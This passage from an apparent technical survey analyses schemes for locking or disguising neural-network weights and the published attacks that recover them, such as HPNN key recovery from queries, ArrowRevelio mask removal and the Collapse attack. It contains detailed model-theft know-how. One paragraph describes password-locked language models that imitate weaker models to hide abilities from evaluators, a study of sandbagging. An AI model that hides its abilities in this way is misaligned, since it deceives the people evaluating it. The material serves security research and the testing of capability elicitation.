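| NNSplitter, on a VGG-11 network | 92.39% | 10.78% | 48.75%, with 5,000 pictures |
| ADALOC | 91.26% | 10.00% | 26.6%, with up to 10,000 pictures |

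The attackers in these tests have the locked file and some labelled pictures and know how the lock works, but they have no working device to query. According to Alam and Mukhopadhyay, HPNN's designers tested an attacker with the same access, and fine-tuning with 10% of the training data brought an HPNN-locked model back to 78.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Dorfmeister and colleagues consider a weaker attacker, who has the file but cannot run the target machine or query its PUF, which their experiments simulate in software. They leave attackers who can watch the program run to future work.

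Fine-tuning results are hard to interpret unless they are compared with what the same attacker could achieve by training a new model on the same pictures, without the stolen weights. A score of 83% after fine-tuning with 10,000 pictures may be due more to the pictures than to the weights. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* does not report this comparison. HPNN's designers made it and found that fine-tuning from a random wrong key took more computation than training from scratch.

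A very low score can also mean that the attack was poor. Deep-Lock's fine-tuned models never did better than guessing, even with 5,000 labelled pictures, which are enough to train a small network from scratch to well above 10% accuracy. The locked weights are probably a terrible starting point for training. If the substitution produces random-looking 32-bit numbers, about one in 256 will be infinite or undefined, which is nearly 4,900 of the 1.25 million weights in the CIFAR-10 model, and many others will be enormous. The test therefore suggests that the locked weights do not help someone who trains them without first undoing the substitution, but it does not measure how hard the substitution is to undo.

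Deep-Lock's encryption may be easy to undo if the attacker knows some of the original weights, as they might if the model was adapted from a public one. The attacker can look up a locked weight in the reverse table and XOR the result with the original weight to get that weight's key. In AES-128, any four consecutive 32-bit words of the key schedule determine all the others. If Deep-Lock gives each 32-bit weight the next word of the schedule, four known neighbouring weights would unlock the entire model. Full AES uses the same table, but it repeats the substitution over ten rounds and mixes the data between them, so known text does not expose the key in this way. Alam and Mukhopadhyay did not test an attacker who knows some of the original weights.

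ADALOC's fine-tuning results raise a similar doubt. With up to 20% of the training data, the attacker recovered only 28.3% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. A simple linear classifier trained from scratch on that many pictures gets around 80%. The attacker would have done better without the stolen file, which suggests that the test used a weak attack.

### Improving a wrong key

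A wrong-key test shows how the model performs for an attacker who guesses only once, but a real attacker can change the guess, see whether the model improves, and keep the changes that help.

*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* includes a simple attack of this kind. The attacker starts with a random key for the 48 values in a 4×4 colour block, tries swapping each of the 1,128 pairs of positions in the key, and keeps a swap if it raises accuracy on a batch of labelled pictures. For the password-based transformation, random wrong keys gave 18.38% accuracy on average, the improved key gave 80.97%, and the correct key gave 92.29%. The attacker did not need the password because the network had learned to rely on the unencrypted values and ignore the encrypted ones.

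The other transformations resisted the attack better. The improved keys gave 25.66% for shuffling, 37.44% for inversion and 11.00% for all three combined. But the program was not a strong attack. The key for inversion is a list of 48 zeros and ones, and the program searches by swapping two entries, which never changes the number of ones. It can therefore reach the correct key only if its random starting key has the right number of ones, which is true of about one start in twelve. Changing one entry at a time would remove this obstacle.

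An attacker can make progress because a nearly correct key gives a nearly correct model, whereas a good cipher gives no sign that a guess is close. With inversion, one wrong entry out of 48 lowers accuracy by 9.68 percentage points on average. With shuffling, swapping two entries lowers accuracy by only 1.79 points.

A scheme with more possible keys can even give weaker protection. The inversion key for a 2×2 block has 12 entries and only 4,096 possible values, which an attacker can try one by one. The key for a 16×16 block has 768 entries, which allow far too many possible values to search. But at that block size, random wrong keys still gave 88.27% accuracy, against 92.68% for the right key, so an attacker can skip the search and use almost any key.

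### What the other weights give away

There are about 2^4,600 ways to choose NNSplitter's 275 altered positions, but an attacker does not have to find them all at once, or even exactly. Zhou and colleagues raised accuracy well above guessing, though never to 50%, without locating any of the altered weights. They limited all the weights to a narrower range, which shrinks the largest ones. Because the original values were all close to zero, an attacker who found the positions could probably set those weights to zero and recover most of the accuracy.

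A file that gives only 10% accuracy can also still be valuable. NNSplitter leaves more than 99.99% of the trained weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested how useful such weights are for other tasks. They used NNSplitter and two similar schemes, *AdvParams* and CoreLocker, to lock a ResNet-152 that recognised handwritten digits, then fine-tuned each locked model on a different set of pictures without the key.

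| Lock | Digits, before fine-tuning | CIFAR-10, after | CIFAR-100, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 10.62% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 10.00% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 10.00% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| Unlocked model | 98.29% | 94.27% | 87.35% |

The models locked with AdvParams and NNSplitter came within about three percentage points of the unlocked model. A competing designer ran this test, and the networks started from public weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so an attacker could probably have done just as well by starting from those weights. The experiment still shows that a locked model at 10% accuracy can be almost as good a starting point as an unlocked one.

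In the same comparison, ADALOC's accuracy without the key stayed at 10.00% on CIFAR-10 and 1.02% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. But ADALOC confines all updates to the key, so removing the key removes everything the model learned about the new task. The separate fine-tuning attack is the fairer comparison, though its results are doubtful.

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that removing the key makes the model unusable. It shows that removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest weights in each of $L$ layers reduces an upper bound on the variance of the network's outputs by a factor of at least

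$$(1-\alpha)^{L}$$

With 5% removed from each of 20 layers, the bound falls to about 36% of its original value. But a classifier chooses the category with the highest score, so its accuracy does not change if all the scores shrink by the same factor. Small outputs alone therefore do not make a model useless. The measured fall in accuracy to 10% is better evidence that the model is useless, but only to a user who does not try to repair it.

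Copies of machine-bound models may need little repair. In an example from Dorfmeister and colleagues' program listing, a model's accuracy falls from 97% to 75%. A thief could find 75% good enough for some purposes, and fine-tuning would start from a model that is already mostly right.

Researchers have also locked language models with passwords for a different reason, to test whether safety evaluators can find abilities a model hides. The model performs well when the prompt contains the password and otherwise imitates a weaker model. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability completely. It could also recover abilities the demonstrations did not cover, including some locked with different passwords. The attacker here has the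 weights and never learns the password. The attack can work because training taught the model when to use its abilities without removing them from the weights.

### Reading HPNN's key from its answers

A paying customer often has both the public file and a working device. The key is hidden inside the device, but the customer can run inputs through it and see the outputs. *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that recovers HPNN's key from these outputs. The attacker needs the device's score for each category, but no training data.

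The attack uses the shape of the ReLU, which is flat on one side of zero and slopes upwards on the other. The key bit decides which side is flat, but it doesn't move the point where the two sides meet, because zero with its sign flipped is still zero. The attacker can therefore calculate from the public weights where a neuron's total is exactly zero, then query the device on either side of that point.

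Suppose that a layer has two neurons, whose totals before any flip are

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2$$

The attacker wants the key bit of the first neuron. At the input (0.8, 0.2), $z_1$ is 0 and $z_2$ is 0.6. Raising or lowering both coordinates by the same amount changes $z_1$ but not $z_2$, so any change in the device's answer must come from the first neuron.

| Input | $z_1$ before any flip | First neuron's output if the key bit is 0 | If the key bit is 1 |
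|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.20) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.85, 0.25) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (0.75, 0.15) | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The bit is 0 if the answer changes when the inputs go up, and 1 if it changes when they go down. The attacker does not need to know the second neuron's key bit, because that neuron gives the same output for all three inputs.

In a real network, the program finds the zero point by following a random straight line through the input space until the neuron's total changes sign. It then repeatedly halves the interval containing the change. It does this on the attacker's own computer, using the public weights. Next, it solves linear equations to find a direction that changes only the chosen neuron. The calculation for a later layer depends on the key bits in earlier layers, so the attack starts at the first layer and works forwards.

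As with the password check built from a ReLU, finding the bits one at a time takes far less work than searching for the whole key. On a simple network for handwritten digits, Li and colleagues recovered keys of 32, 64 and 128 bits with 156, 252 and 444 queries, which is three queries per bit plus 60. Recovering the 128-bit key took 0.35 seconds.

The method may not work by itself if a layer has more neurons than an earlier one, because there may be no input direction that changes one neuron and leaves the rest alone. In that case, the program replaces each unknown sign with an adjustable number between −1 and 1, trains these numbers until the public model gives the same answers as the device, and then rounds each number to the nearest sign.

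One wrong bit would spoil the calculations for the next layer, so the program checks the recovered bits before moving on. It uses them to predict points where the next layer's neurons should be at zero. The device's answers should bend at each point, because a ReLU switches between flat and sloping there. If most of the bends are missing, the program changes the least certain bits and tries again.

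With these additions, the attack recovered every key bit in all 12 tests. A 196-bit key in an 18-layer ResNet took about 123,000 queries and 21 minutes on one graphics card. In a vision transformer, an image classifier with 12 attention blocks, a key of the same length took about 96,000 queries and just under two hours. The attack is proven to finish eventually, but the proof allows the number of checks to grow exponentially with the number of key bits in a layer, so the evidence that it is fast comes from these experiments. Li and colleagues also explain how to adapt the attack to locks that multiply by other numbers or change single weights, but they did not test those versions.

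The same experiments show the weakness of the wrong-key test in another way. With 64 key bits in the ResNet, 16 random wrong keys gave an average accuracy of 95.2%, the same as the right key. With wrong keys, the transformer lost only 0.2 percentage points. An attacker who only wanted to use these models would not have needed the key. Li and colleagues built the locked models themselves, with at most 196 protected neurons, and a lock with many more flipped neurons might reduce accuracy more.

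### A lock designed to resist the attack

The same research group then designed *LLA*, a lock for language models (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Large models can tolerate a lot of damage. The paper cites an experiment in which removing a quarter of Llama2-13B's layers reduced performance only slightly, and in its own tests HPNN's sign flips had little effect on most models. LLA therefore concentrates on outliers, the few unusually large internal values that a language model depends on heavily.

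LLA chooses one block of the model, the first or second in the models tested, and finds the neurons that contribute most to its outliers. It mixes their values with a fixed rotation so that no single neuron matters much more than the others. The key then determines how a small circuit in the processor rearranges the mixed values in groups of 16. The owner adjusts the next layer to match. Leaving out the parts that LLA does not change, the block computes

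$$Y = \sigma(X\,\tilde{W}_{\text{up}})\,R\,K\,\tilde{W}_{\text{down}}$$

Here $X$ is the block's input, $\sigma$ its activation function, $R$ the rotation and $K$ the secret rearrangement. The two matrices with tildes are the adjusted public weights. The owner can lock an existing model without retraining it, and a 7,168-bit key adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

Li and colleagues tested LLA against a stronger attacker than most designers assume, one who has the file, a working device to query and some training data. The most effective attack resembled the training step used against HPNN, with adjustable numbers in place of the unknown rearrangement. It put at most 86% of the values back in their correct positions when LLA protected 256 neurons, and at most 38% when LLA protected 8,192. When Li and colleagues replaced the rearrangement with sign flips in the same place, the attack recovered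 the complete key of one model. This is good evidence that rearranging is harder to undo than flipping, at least by this kind of training.

Each attack run lasted at most two hours on one graphics card, and the paper reports the best of three attempts. The complete attack on HPNN had taken almost two hours for a much smaller model. Someone trying to steal a valuable language model could spend weeks and use many processors.

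Li and colleagues did not run their earlier bit-by-bit attack against LLA. They argue that it would fail because all the key bits are in a layer wider than its input, where an attacker often cannot change one neuron at a time, and because the rotation ties the bits together so that the attacker cannot solve for them separately. Both arguments apply to the attack as published, but an attacker could try a different one. The model's other layers are public, so the attacker can calculate everything that enters the rearrangement, and the block's output is linear in $K$. If the attacker could work backwards from the device's answers to that output, they could find a working replacement for $K\tilde{W}_{\text{down}}$ by solving linear equations. Working backwards through the later layers may be difficult, but the width of the locked layer does not prevent it.

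The paper acknowledges that an attacker with enough computing power can use the device's answers to train a replacement for the whole locked block without finding the key.

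## Disguised weights on a machine the owner does not control

HPNN and LLA keep a small secret in hardware and leave most of the model's weights readable. Other designs disguise whole weight matrices and use a trusted execution environment (TEE) to cancel the disguise while the model runs. These designs are for phones, laptops and other machines whose owners can read everything outside the TEE.

A TEE could run the whole model, but slowly, because it usually runs on the main processor and has little protected memory. A graphics processor (GPU) is much faster, but the machine's owner can read its memory. Some recent NVIDIA server GPUs isolate their memory, but most devices people own do not have them. Designers therefore run the heavy arithmetic on the GPU and keep the secrets in the TEE.

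### Disguise, compute, correct

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is multiplying a matrix of inputs $X$ by a matrix of weights $W$. The TEE first turns $W$ into a disguised matrix $\widetilde{W}$ and sends it to the GPU. For each input, the GPU computes $X\widetilde{W}$ and returns the result, which the TEE corrects to $XW$. The TEE then carries out the lighter steps, such as the activation function, and sends the GPU the input for the next layer. The disguise does not change the final answers.

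The safest disguise is a mask of random numbers, one for every weight:

$$\widetilde{W} = W + R, \qquad X\widetilde{W} - XR = XW$$

If the numbers in $R$ are large and random, the disguised matrix reveals almost nothing about $W$. But the TEE has to compute $XR$, and $R$ is as big as $W$. Many of the matrices in BERT, a small language model, have 768 rows and 768 columns, so each row of $X$ takes 589,824 multiplications. The TEE would have to do as many multiplications as the GPU, which is no less work than computing $XW$ itself. It cannot compute $XR$ in advance, because $X$ is different each time.

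Designers therefore use disguises with a simple structure. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, identify four basic kinds. (This Zhou is not the designer of NNSplitter.)

| Disguise | What the GPU holds | How the TEE corrects the result | Operations per row of input, for a 768 × 768 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse mask: change a few weights | $W + S$ | Subtract $XS$ | One per changed weight |
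| Low-rank mask: add multiples of $r$ shared columns | $W + AB^{\top}$ | Subtract $(XA)B^{\top}$ | $1{,}536 \times r$ |
| Permutation: reorder the columns | $W\Pi$ | Put the columns back in order | No arithmetic |
| Scaling: multiply each column by its own factor | $WD$ | Divide each column by its factor | 768 |

NNSplitter uses a sparse mask and TransLinkGuard a permutation. Two other schemes, SOTER and TSQP, scale the weights, and LoRO adds a low-rank mask.

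### Matching directions

The owner of a specialised model often starts with a public one and trains it further on private data. This fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. *Game of Arrows* (Pengli Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this fact to attack five widely used disguises. Its attack, ArrowMatch, treats each column of a weight matrix as an arrow. Scaling changes an arrow's length and reordering changes its position, but neither changes its direction.

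Suppose that a public matrix has the columns $a = (2, 0, 1)$, $b = (-1, 2, 2)$ and $c = (-1, -2, 0)$. Fine-tuning turns them into $a' = (2.1, 0, 1)$, $b' = (-1, 2.1, 2)$ and $c' = (-1.1, -2.1, 0)$. The TEE multiplies these by 3, 4 and 2, and gives them to the GPU in a secret order. The attacker compares directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones:

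$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

| Column on the GPU | Similarity to $a$ | To $b$ | To $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.2, −4.2, 0) | −0.42 | −0.44 | 1.00 |
| (6.3, 0, 3) | 1.00 | −0.01 | −0.40 |
| (−4, 8.4, 8) | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.47 |

A matrix with 768 columns has about $2^{6259}$ possible orders, but the attacker finds the right one by comparing pairs of columns, because the matches are obvious. ArrowMatch then estimates the columns' original lengths by training on examples labelled with the model's answers.

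### A shared mask

Pengli Wang and colleagues also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which changes the directions. It combines the columns $w_j$ of the private matrix into one mask column $v$, using secret coefficients $k_j$. It then scales each column, adds a different multiple of $v$, and reorders the results:

$$v = \sum_{j} k_j w_j, \qquad \overline{w}_i = p_i w_i + q_i v$$

The correction takes little computation because the TEE needs only one extra product, $Xv$, for the whole matrix. In the example, if all the coefficients $k_j$ are 1, the mask column is $a' + b' + c' = (0, 0, 3)$. Adding 10, 20 and 40 times this column gives (−2.2, −4.2, 30), (6.3, 0, 63) and (−4, 8.4, 128). All three are now closer in direction to $b$ than to any other public column, so matching by direction fails. In the designers' tests, ArrowMatch did hardly better against ArrowCloak than an attacker who could only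 query the model.

The designers also gave a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak, based on Learning with Errors (LWE), one of the problems behind the 2020 construction of iO. In this problem, someone chooses a secret list of numbers $s$ and publishes many pairs $(a_i, b_i)$ such that

$$b_i = \langle a_i, s \rangle + e_i \bmod q$$

Each $a_i$ is a random list, $\langle a_i, s \rangle$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and $e_i$ is a small random error. Without the errors, anyone could find $s$ by ordinary algebra. With them, and with numbers that wrap around at $q$, the problem seems to be hard, and several modern encryption standards rely on it. ArrowCloak's designers pointed out that their scheme satisfies a similar equation:

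$$W_{\text{public}} = W_{\text{disguised}}\,\widetilde{H}^{-1} + (W_{\text{public}} - W_{\text{private}})$$

Here $\widetilde{H}^{-1}$, which reverses the disguise, plays the part of the secret, and the changes made by fine-tuning play the part of the errors.

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this argument does not establish that ArrowCloak is hard to break. A proof would have to turn any LWE problem into an ArrowCloak model, so that a program that broke ArrowCloak would also solve LWE. The designers did the reverse and wrote ArrowCloak as an LWE problem. At best, this would show that someone who can solve LWE can break ArrowCloak. ArrowCloak could still be easy to break, because many easy problems are special cases of hard ones. For example, the travelling salesman problem is hard in general but easy with only three cities.

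The equation also fails when the designers convert the weights into whole numbers, as LWE requires. If they multiply every number by 1,000 and round, 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 becomes 500 × 400 = 200, but 500 × 400 is 200,000. The published argument includes no step to correct this. The numbers also aren't random in the way LWE assumes, because the disguised weights and the "errors" both depend on the same private weights.

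The designers had checked that the changes from fine-tuning followed a bell curve, as LWE errors often do. When Liu and colleagues applied the same check to six models, all 73 protected layers of a BERT model passed, but only 1 of 48 layers in an image classifier did. Their attack worked on both models despite their different results. It also worked on a model they built with artificial changes that followed a bell curve, matching 99.9% of the columns.

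*MOSAIC*, a preprint Chiang and colleagues released on 31 July 2026, also criticises the LWE argument. According to Liu and colleagues, it points out that the scheme's output looks different if fresh random noise replaces the real changes from fine-tuning. This undermines the argument but does not recover any weights.

### Removing the mask

The weakness that Liu and colleagues exploit is that every column receives a multiple of the same mask. In the example, the three masked columns differ mainly in their third number, which ranges from 30 to 128, while the others stay between −4.2 and 8.4. An attacker who notices this can ignore the third number in both the public and the disguised columns:

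| Column on the GPU, without its third number | Similarity to $a$ | To $b$ | To $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.2, −4.2) | −0.46 | −0.58 | 1.00 |
| (6.3, 0) | 1.00 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| (−4, 8.4) | −0.43 | 1.00 | −0.62 |

The right matches are obvious again. The attacker then fits each disguised column as closely as possible with a multiple of the public column plus some amount of mask. For (−2.2, −4.2, 30), the best fit is 2.12 times $c$ plus a mask of (0, 0, 30). Subtracting the mask and dividing by 2.12 gives (−1.04, −1.98, 0). The private column was (−1.1, −2.1, 0), so the recovered column has the right direction but is about 6% too short.

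This procedure cannot recover changes that fine-tuning made in the mask's direction. The attacker does not know how much of the 30 came from the mask, so the third number in the recovered column effectively comes from the public model.

The full attack, ArrowRevelio, does not need to be told where the mask points. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that finds the directions in which the columns of a matrix vary most, and takes the main one as the mask. Three columns would give only a rough estimate, but real matrices have hundreds. Liu and colleagues prove that the angle $\theta$ between the estimate and the true mask satisfies

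$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{2\delta}{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ measures the strength of the mask and $\delta$ the strength of everything else in the disguised matrix. The mask is a sum of many columns, so in a wider matrix it is usually longer and easier to find. In the three models for which they measured it, the estimate was never off by more than 0.032 degrees.

ArrowRevelio matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in six models. The rebuilt versions of three classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. A rebuilt model for outlining polyps in medical images agreed with the original on 98.35% of its output. Two rebuilt image generators matched the originals less exactly. One, for example, drew the same emoji as the original but with different accessories and backgrounds. The attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds and needed no queries or training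 data.

### One attack for a whole family

ArrowRevelio breaks one scheme, and a designer might hope to stop it by combining the four basic disguises in another way. Zhou and colleagues prove that this produces nothing new. However many times a designer applies them, and in whatever order, the result can be written as

$$\widetilde{W} = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

with one sparse mask $S$, one low-rank mask $L$, one scaling $D$ and one permutation $\Pi$. The proof depends on simple facts. For example, reordering the columns and then scaling them gives the same result as scaling them first, provided that each factor stays with its column. Two low-rank masks also add up to a single low-rank mask, though its rank may be higher. An attack on the combined form therefore covers every scheme in the family.

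The Collapse attack exploits a precaution used in several schemes, which change the disguise from time to time, as a user might change an encryption key. The underlying weights stay the same, so someone who records several disguised versions can compare them.

Collapse first finds which columns correspond in two versions. It takes $k$ columns from each and counts how many of the $2k$ columns are linearly independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. If the two selections contain the same original columns, the count is $k + 2r$, because scaling adds no new directions and each version's rank-$r$ mask adds $r$. With $k = 32$ and $r = 2$, the count is 36. If five columns in one selection have no partner in the other, it is 41. The program swaps columns until the count stops falling, then pairs them one by one.

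Collapse removes the low-rank masks by taking two separate groups of columns from a pair of versions. The groups contain different weights, so the only directions they share are those of the masks. A second pair of versions, with different masks, reveals the part of each column that the first pair's masks conceal. Collapse can therefore recover the changes along the mask that ArrowRevelio loses, but it needs at least four versions.

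This leaves the weights with a sparse mask, in an unknown order and at an unknown scale. The attack first needs the public base model at this step. It matches columns by direction, replaces weights that differ suspiciously from the public ones, adjusts the columns' lengths, and trains the result on at most 1% of the original training data.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task. The table gives average accuracy.

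| What the attacker starts from, before training on 1% of the data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weights disguised by ArrowCloak, used as they are | 40.97% |
| The public base model (the black-box baseline) | 62.51% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse from ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse from all four disguises combined | 89.97% |
| The private model, undisguised (the white-box limit) | 91.11% |

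Collapse reached 1.45 times the black-box baseline against five published schemes, including ArrowCloak, close to the white-box limit of 1.46 times. As with Deep-Lock and ADALOC, fine-tuning the disguised weights worked less well than ignoring them, so judging a scheme by fine-tuning alone makes it look much safer than it is.

The ratio of 1.45 probably overstates how much the attack adds, because the baseline looks weak. For SST-2, a task of classifying sentences as positive or negative, 1% of the data is about 670 sentences. BERT reached only 58.20% accuracy after training on these, and guessing gives about 50%. A better-trained baseline would reduce the ratio, but the stolen models would still be almost as accurate as the originals, which is the more important result. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, and all the tasks were classification.

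Changing the disguise more often can weaken the protection, since each change gives the attacker another version to compare. The sparse mask stayed the same in these tests. Zhou and colleagues also outline an attack on schemes that change all four parts, but they do not report testing it.

### A disguise without secure hardware

TaylorMLP does not use a trusted execution environment. Yang and colleagues broke it for a few cents per model, without needing a public base model or several versions to compare.

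A made-up activation function, $\mathrm{Act}(u) = u^3$, shows how the attack works. Suppose that a secret weight $W$ is 5, and that the hidden value $u$, which is the sum of a published number and a secret offset, is 2. The developer publishes the first two coefficients after the constant term:

$$\Theta_1 = W \cdot 3u^2 = 60, \qquad \Theta_2 = W \cdot \frac{6u}{2} = 30$$

The attacker divides $2\Theta_2$ by $\Theta_1$. The weight cancels, leaving $2/u = 1$, so $u$ is 2. Dividing 60 by 12 then gives the weight, 5.

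With real activation functions, the attacker needs a numerical search instead of a one-line calculation, but can still solve for each weight separately. Rounding caused failures for less than 1% of the weights, at some extreme values where the ratio changes too sharply to give a reliable answer.

Yang and colleagues point out that switching to a better scheme would not protect the files already published. Designs with a TEE have the same problem if someone has recorded the GPU's memory.

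### Stronger disguises and their cost

Raising the rank of the mask is the most direct defense against ArrowRevelio. With rank $r$, each column receives a combination of $r$ mask columns instead of a multiple of a single mask column. Liu and colleagues tested this on a BERT model that classifies sentences as positive or negative.

| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Same answers as the original | TEE's correction work, compared with doing all the products itself |
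|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

As the rank of the masks rises, the attack still finds the order of the columns, but the rebuilt model gets worse because the masks cover more of what fine-tuning changed. At rank 512, the rebuilt model agrees with the original about as often as a coin toss would. But the TEE then does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, so the defence has the same problem as a fully random mask. These amounts of arithmetic are operation counts, not measured times.

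Even a high rank may not protect the weights if the TEE also changes the disguise. This test gave the attacker only one version and no training data. An attacker with four versions could try to remove the masks as Collapse does. Zhou and colleagues' conditions for that step allow ranks well above the rank of 2 in their BERT example, though matching the columns would become harder.

They propose a different defence, which mixes the columns. Each column on the GPU becomes a combination of two original ones, so it no longer points in the direction of either. The mixing is cheap to undo because it works on pairs of columns, using small matrices such as

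$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \alpha \\ \beta & 1 + \alpha\beta \end{pmatrix}$$

whose inverse is equally simple. A second addition mixes the rows as well, and the TEE mixes the inputs in a matching way so that the final result is still correct.

With both additions, the average accuracy of the models that Collapse recovered fell from 89.67% to 62.23%, the same as the black-box baseline. On one task, however, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights still reached 66.94%, against a baseline of 51.17%.

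Zhou and colleagues say they do not claim general security for this design. They tested it only against Collapse, an attack they had built for the older disguises, and leave attacks on the mixing itself to future work. ArrowCloak did well in a similar test against ArrowMatch, but ArrowRevelio broke it a year later.

Mixing the columns alone would probably not be enough. A matrix with 768 columns has only 294,528 pairs of columns, so an attacker could check which pair of public columns combines to give each disguised one. Mixing the rows as well makes this comparison much harder. An earlier scheme, GroupCover, also mixes columns, but it chooses the groups by how far apart the columns are. Zhou and colleagues note that the public model may therefore reveal the groups.

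The prototype of the new design is about as fast as ArrowCloak, taking 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT compared with ArrowCloak's 923. The GPU accounted for only about 6 milliseconds of ArrowCloak's time, and almost all the rest went on moving data and correcting results. At that speed, a single pass through BERT's 12 blocks would take about 11 seconds. The prototype ran in Python, so a finished product should be faster, but a low number of operations does not guarantee a fast system.

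Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, protect image networks, which use small filters in place of large matrices. Their scheme, ConvShatter, subtracts a random combination of filters $K_j$ from each secret filter $W_i$, adds decoys, and shuffles the filters and their input channels:

$$W_i' = W_i - \sum_j c_j K_j$$

Existing attacks reportedly did no better than guessing. In the efficient version, however, the owner subtracts the same sum from every filter in a layer before deploying the model, so $W_1' - W_2'$ equals $W_1 - W_2$. An attacker who compares differences between filters can therefore ignore the mask and faces only the decoys and the secret orders.

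### Keeping part of the model back

An owner can also withhold the most valuable part of the weights instead of disguising them. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) splits each chosen weight matrix in two. A trusted machine keeps a small part that contains most of the useful information, and the customer's device gets the rest and does most of the computation. Both machines take part in every answer, so the device needs a connection to the trusted machine.

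The device might learn the withheld part from the messages it receives. SLIP prevents this by adding random noise to them. Unlike a random mask on the weights, this noise need not slow down each answer. If the trusted machine sends $x + r$ in place of $x$, the device computes

$$(x + r)W = xW + rW$$

The noise $r$ does not depend on the input, so the trusted machine can compute $rW$ in advance and subtract it later. It needs fresh noise for each input, because using the same noise for two inputs would reveal the difference between them.

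Refael and colleagues describe SLIP as "provably secure" and define two separate requirements. The protocol is secure if the messages reveal nothing to the device that it could not learn by querying the complete model. The split is safe if the exposed weights do not help an attacker copy the model better than queries alone would.

The security guarantee covers the messages, but the claim that large language models can be split safely is a hypothesis. The paper supports it with experiments in which fine-tuning the exposed part restored only some of the lost performance. If fine-tuning restores too much, the paper suggests giving the device less of the model, which leaves more work for the trusted machine. As with ArrowCloak, an attacker might do better if the private model began as a public one, because the public weights could stand in for the withheld part.

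### Models with no public relative

The published attacks depend on a public base model to different degrees.

| Attack | Disguised versions needed | Public base model | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch | One | Needed to match columns | Yes |
| ArrowRevelio | One | Needed to match columns | No |
| Collapse | Four or more, to remove low-rank masks | Needed only in the last stage | Up to 1% of the training data |
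| The attack on TaylorMLP | One | Not needed | No |

ArrowRevelio needs the exact base model, not just one with the same architecture. When Liu and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned GPT-2 using a GPT-2 that someone else had trained separately as the base, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the rebuilt model's accuracy was 51.83%, close to guessing. With the right base, they matched every column and accuracy reached 91.06%.

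Keeping the base model's name secret gives little protection, however, because the attacker can try every public model of the right shape and see which one produces clear matches. The right GPT-2 scored 0.805 for match clarity, and the wrong one scored 0.009.

A company that trained its model from scratch would be safe from ArrowRevelio as published. The attacker could still remove ArrowCloak's mask, since that step uses only the disguised weights, but would have no public columns to compare with the result. The first two stages of Collapse would also still remove the low-rank masks, but the order and scale of the columns would remain unknown.

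An attacker may also be able to recover the order and scale by watching the machine run, without a public model or an attack on the TEE. Zhou and colleagues assume that the input to each layer is visible on the GPU, and the older disguises do not alter that input. In some layers, the input is the previous layer's output after a known activation function. An attacker could record many of these inputs and look for the recovered column that produces each one.

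## What a user can recover by running the model

A customer of an online service can't see the model's weights and can only choose inputs and read the answers. For small networks, this is enough to recover the whole function, even if the model is obfuscated.

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compared a user who queries a model with a cryptographer attacking a cipher. The cryptographer chooses each message after seeing how the cipher encrypted the earlier ones, and designers build ciphers to keep the key secret even then. Neural network designers aim for accuracy, and nothing in ordinary training makes the weights hard to work out from the answers. Cryptographers took decades to learn how to resist chosen messages, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would be "deeply surprising" if networks resisted them by accident.

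*Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) describes the mathematical difference between ciphers and neural networks, which both alternate linear and nonlinear steps. In a good cipher, changing a single input bit affects nonlinear steps throughout the cipher. A small change to a ReLU network's input changes the output in proportion until a neuron switches on or off.

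### One neuron

Take a network with a single neuron:

$$f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x - 6) + 1$$

Inputs 0 and 1 both give 1, while 3, 4 and 5 give 7, 13 and 19. The last three answers lie on a line with slope 6 that equals 1 at $x = 2$, so the function is flat up to 2 and then rises with slope 6. An attacker who knows that there is only one neuron can predict every answer.

The attacker still does not know the weights, because many sets of weights give this function:

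$$2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x-6)+1 \;=\; 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-4)+1 \;=\; 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)+1$$

In any ReLU network, the owner can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The network's outputs stay the same, so a user cannot tell from queries which version the owner has.

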